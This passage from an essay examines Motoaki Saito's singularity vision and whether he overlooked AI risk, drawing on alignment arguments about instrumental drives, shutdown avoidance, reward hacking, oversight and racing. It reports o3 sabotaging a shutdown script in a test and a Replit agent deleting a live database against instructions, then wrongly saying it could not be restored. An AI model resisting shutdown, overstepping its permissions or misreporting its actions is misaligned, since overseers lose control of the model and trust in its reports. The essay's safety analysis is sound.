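Under his equation, however, a country that adopts AGI ten years late grows as fast as the leader once it has the same technology and invests the same share of its output. It remains poorer, but the ratio between their incomes stops growing. For the ratio to keep growing, the leaders would have to keep their best technology to themselves or use their head start to hold others back, as the colonial powers did.

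In the 2016 article, Saito came closest to explaining how everyone could enjoy abundance after a contest that some nations lose. He expected that without money, global competition would no longer be necessary, and wars, conflicts and terrorism over money or resources would cease. He also imagined using AI to develop a virus (presumably a computer virus) that would make a large nuclear arsenal a danger to its owner, so that no country or organisation would keep one.

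Both ideas concern a world that already has the technology. Neither covers what a country losing the race should expect in the meantime, or why the winner would share. Countries also fight over territory, religion and security, and free food would not settle those disputes.

The two halves of Saito's vision fit together best if the winner's discoveries spread. Once a supercomputer had found a good reactor design, any country with the necessary industry could build the reactor, and a Japanese success would benefit everyone. But then a country could become rich without coming first, and the speed of its supercomputers would be a poor measure of its power. If the winner kept the design secret, computing power would be national power, but other countries wouldn't get the free energy.

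## Whether Saito saw superintelligence as a danger

Saito thought humanity might die out before it reached the singularity. In his slides, talks and interviews, and in another scholar's long summary of his ideas, he connected this danger with war and with people preparing badly or too late. He did not discuss whether a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, might pursue aims its makers had not intended. Researchers call the challenge of preventing this the alignment problem, and people who shared a stage with Saito were talking about it by 2015.

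### What he said about danger

Saito's starkest warning was that humanity might vanish from the universe without seeing the real singularity if people mishandled the pre-singularity or were seriously late in responding to it. Shumpei Kumon (2017), a scholar of the information society at Tama University, quotes the warning in a footnote in *近代の成熟と新文明の出現* ("The Maturing of the Modern Age and the Emergence of a New Civilisation"). Kumon drew on Saito's first book, a conversation in the magazine WIRED and a talk to a study group, but he does not say which of them the quotation comes from.

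Saito warned of extinction, as AI-risk researchers do, but he had other causes in mind. In Kumon's summary, a badly handled cyberwar or nuclear war could bring civilisation to a tragic end, and global warming and enormous solar flares would remain unsolved problems. Saito suggested that the state could guarantee everyone an income or hand out a new kind of currency, or that each household could have its own small fusion reactor and plant factory. These proposals answer some of the questions about distribution that his 2016 article leaves open, but none of them limits what AI may do.

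His fear of cyberwar is also hard to reconcile with his idea of having AI develop a virus against nuclear arsenals. Such a virus would be one of the most dangerous cyberweapons ever made, and a country that discovered the virus might use its warheads while it still could.

Saito was much more relaxed in a 2016 conversation with the software entrepreneur Ryo Shimizu, which Kumon also quotes. He described six stages in the growth of the connectome, the network of connections between a brain's cells. The simplest belongs to a roundworm, which has about 350 neurons and can, he said, detect early cancer from a drop of urine with 95.8% accuracy. The human brain is the second stage, and the other four are connectomes the size of the Earth, the galaxy, the universe and a "super-universe". Saito concluded that we still have plenty of room to evolve and shouldn't panic over a mere singularity.

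The argument depends on whether "we" includes the planet-sized connectome. People lose nothing when it overtakes the human brain if it is a later form of humanity. But if it is something separate that people happened to build, they have good reason to ask what it will do with them, and they can't tell that from the number of its connections.

According to JST, Saito said in the panel discussion at the 2017 symposium that the new theories would probably have a greater impact than anyone imagined. He said that society would change drastically, that people would change too, and that it was important to prepare now, but did not say how. Ryoji Noyori was more specific in his closing speech. He left open whether a superintelligence would bring utopia or dystopia, cited the history of nuclear research as a reminder that well-meant work can end in catastrophe, and asked whether states, companies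 or individuals would control AI.

Kentaro Watanabe came closest to asking Saito directly about danger, in the 2016 interview. Saito had just said that his loop of AI and supercomputer would verify hypotheses far beyond human wisdom. Watanabe laughed and said this might be frightening. Saito answered that he had not foreseen it when he wrote his book, then moved on to when the AI engine would be ready.

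The published version of the exchange contains no reply about danger, but that is weak evidence of indifference. Watanabe was half joking, and editors of interviews routinely shorten and reorder answers.

Elsewhere the dangers Saito named were scarcity, disease, disasters, war and Japan falling behind, and AI was part of the solution. His March 2017 slides contain nothing about controlling it. Neither does Dentsu-ho's summary of his 2015 Tokyo talk, unless we count his request for "conscientious" developers. Slides and summaries are short, however, and a 587-page book has room for a good deal that they leave out. (The argument that people must keep the important decisions because AI might run out of control belongs to Inoue's 2026 slides, not to Saito.)

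### The warnings around him

If Saito did overlook the danger of runaway AI, he did so despite warnings. Yuji Ichisugi, who was trying to build brain-like AI himself, spoke about the risks of human-like AI at the same Tokyo conference. Dentsu-ho reported that he thought AI could not wipe out humanity while it was only a tool, but that people could misuse it for weapons, crime or world domination. Once AI surpassed human intelligence, he thought, a runaway system might disable all the safety measures itself. He also rejected the idea of AI as humanity's successor, because he thought artificial systems lack the resilience of living things and would probably perish.

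Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, expressed similar concerns in an interview with Ono, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* He agreed with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should work out how to control AI before it surpasses them. He also wanted advanced AI's highest goals to be the happiness of all and the survival of humanity. According to the first part of Dentsu-ho's report, Yamakawa's laboratory and PEZY both appeared in Tokyo as projects that could reverse Japan's disadvantage.

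Saito had adopted Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but his silence about the dangers of superintelligence could not have come from Kurzweil either, who gave a long chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Kurzweil wrote that absolute protection against AI more intelligent than people was impossible, and he hoped that an open society would pass its values on to the technology. A Japanese translation of the book appeared in 2007.

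Saito could presumably have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, when it came out in English in 2014, since he had made his name with a medical-imaging company in Silicon Valley. The Japanese translation came out only in November 2017, a month before his arrest, but Kumon had cited the English edition that August. Kumon concluded from Bostrom's argument, among others, that the world should agree to ban the development of AGI.

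The version of the singularity that Saito adopted may explain more. Kumon, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes three. In Kurzweil's version, technology improves at an accelerating rate. In the mathematician Vernor Vinge's, machines more intelligent than people make the future impossible to predict. In the version that Yudkowsky shares with the statistician I. J. Good, a machine improves itself and its intelligence explodes. If a machine might become far more intelligent than its makers within days, they need to get its goals right beforehand. If progress comes from hardware improving over a long period, the goals are easier to leave for later, although Kurzweil did not leave them out.

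Writers can also promise abundance while discussing danger. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, David Wood (2025) hopes for "sustainable superabundance for all" but thinks people must hear about the real dangers to reach it. *The Age of Superintelligence*, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, explicitly assumes that superintelligence has arrived safely, then describes a future society. Saito's forecasts depend on the same assumption, but he didn't state it.

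### Intelligence and goals

Four arguments suggest that safety would be hard to achieve. Saito does not answer them in any of these records, so the replies here are reconstructed from the rest of his plan.

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. A system that is very good at designing proteins could design medicines or poisons, and getting better at it would not make the system prefer medicines.

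Saito's AI engine would also need a goal. The loop would probably reward it for hypotheses that succeed in the simulation, and some of these could be false. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected examples of this problem in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In some of them, programs that were supposed to evolve ways of moving exploited errors in the simulated physics. If a fusion simulation mistakenly added a little energy at every step, the engine might propose a reactor that would work only in the simulation. A more capable engine would be better at finding such errors.

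Saito could reply that the engine only proposes hypotheses and people choose what to build, so a bad proposal would result in a failed experiment. That is a good answer as long as people test each result on a small scale first, but this testing brings back some of the slow laboratory work he wanted to avoid.

Saito would need a different answer for 1H, his planned machine with as many neurons and synapses as a person. He might say that a brain-like machine would develop human motives. Bostrom accepted that a faithful copy of someone's brain could inherit that person's motives, but he was much less confident about a machine that borrows only parts of the brain's design. Saito specified how many neurons and synapses 1H would have, so it belongs with the machines that worried Bostrom more.

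### Resources and shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would share some reasons for action. Bostrom later developed the argument. A system that plans ahead to achieve a goal will usually achieve more with additional computing power, and nothing after it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, unless its design prevents this. Yamakawa told Ono that an AI whose only goal is to win at chess might copy itself over the internet, because it cannot learn while it is off.

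The same reasoning applies to a long scientific search, such as testing the million hypotheses that a machine 1,000 times faster could test in 42 days. If the operators stopped the machine after ten days, about three-quarters of the hypotheses would remain untested. With ten times as many computers, it would finish in just over four days. A system that planned ahead could therefore serve its assigned goal by preventing the shutdown or taking over other computers, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive.

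Saito could reply that his engine would not plan ahead in this way. It would extract patterns, print a list of hypotheses and stop. This is probably his strongest answer to any of the four arguments, because Omohundro's reasoning applies only to systems that make plans about the world, and a pattern finder need not make any. Saito could also disconnect the engine from the internet and give it a fixed amount of computing time.

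Keeping the engine this limited is difficult because one that also chose experiments, repaired its own code and ran a laboratory would produce results sooner, and Saito wanted results very soon. Each of these added jobs requires more planning and more access to the outside world.

### Oversight

People can correct a system only if they can tell when it is going wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed a version of this problem, asking how people could supervise an AI when checking everything it does would take too long. The Scientific American essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* predicts that AI will become "inscrutable and uncontrollable" and calls for a halt to development.

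This argument challenges a central part of Saito's scheme, because he regarded theories that no human could construct as its greatest achievement. Suppose the loop designs a drug from a theory that nobody can follow, and the patients in a trial recover. Doctors then know that the drug worked for those patients during the trial. Normally they would use their knowledge of biology to judge what might happen during pregnancy or after 20 years of treatment, but here they would have to rely on the AI for that too.

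If an AI searches through millions of proposals for ones that satisfy its human examiners, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the kind the examiners miss. As a physician, Saito could have pointed out that doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and that long experience can take the place of a theory. But no one had optimised ether to pass a test, as the AI would optimise its proposals to satisfy the examiners.

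He could also have limited the loop to results that people can check, such as mathematical proofs or reactor designs based on known physics. The loop would then be much safer and still very useful, but it would lose many of the results "beyond human wisdom" that distinguished it from an ordinary research programme.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition reduces safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The enmity *e* measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely, to 1, where it considers this as bad as a disaster.

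Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader spends too much on safety, the team in second place will find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The most the leader can afford is:

- *s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the risk falls to 50%, and at 0.2 it falls to zero. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

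Saito's belief that computing power was national power implies a high value of *e*. Every country can see from the TOP500 roughly where its rivals stand. According to Dentsu-ho, Matsuda said in Tokyo that Japan was certain to lose if its rivals kept outspending it. Both he and Saito wanted Japan to catch up.

In the model, adding another strong competitor raises the risk of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three. At maximum enmity, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 75%. Japan would have this effect only if it caught up, as Saito intended.

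Saito's vision of abundance suggests why the race might be less dangerous. If the winner's reactor designs and medicines spread to everyone, a country loses little by coming second, so *e* is low and the leader can take more care. But rival governments would have to believe this during the race, while Saito was telling his own country that supercomputers meant national power.

### Whether capable AI has stayed a tool

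Saito's replies to the first two arguments work best if AI remains a tool that acts only when people use it. Satoshi Kurihara, in *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* ("The Truth about AI Threat Theories and the Coexistence of People and AI"), calls this "tool-type AI" and distinguishes it from "autonomous AI". Companies have since moved towards autonomous AI by selling AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

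In May 2025, the safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. The researchers gave the models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before the end, and told them to let it happen. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. So the model was probably trying to finish its task and had no separate drive to survive. This fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, since he also traces the reason to avoid shutdown to the task. The finding also suggests that clearer instructions can solve the problem, at least in a simple test.

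In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his project's live database during ordinary use, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those used in development.

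Developers give capable systems far more freedom than an engine that only proposes hypotheses would have. The systems sometimes use that freedom in ways nobody asked for, though none of this shows an AI with a secret plan.

Lemkin gave the agent instructions but did not control what it did to his database. This counts against the optimists' answer that people are still in charge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology".

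Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to give AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work, and to rely on ordinary safeguards such as limited permissions and monitoring. People can then remain in control without first solving alignment for a superintelligence. Lemkin got his data back, and Replit's separation of the databases is the kind of safeguard they mean.

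However, their approach depends on people noticing mistakes in time. A mistake among the million hypotheses that Saito's machine could test in six weeks would be much harder to spot than a missing database, since he expected people not to understand most of the hypotheses.
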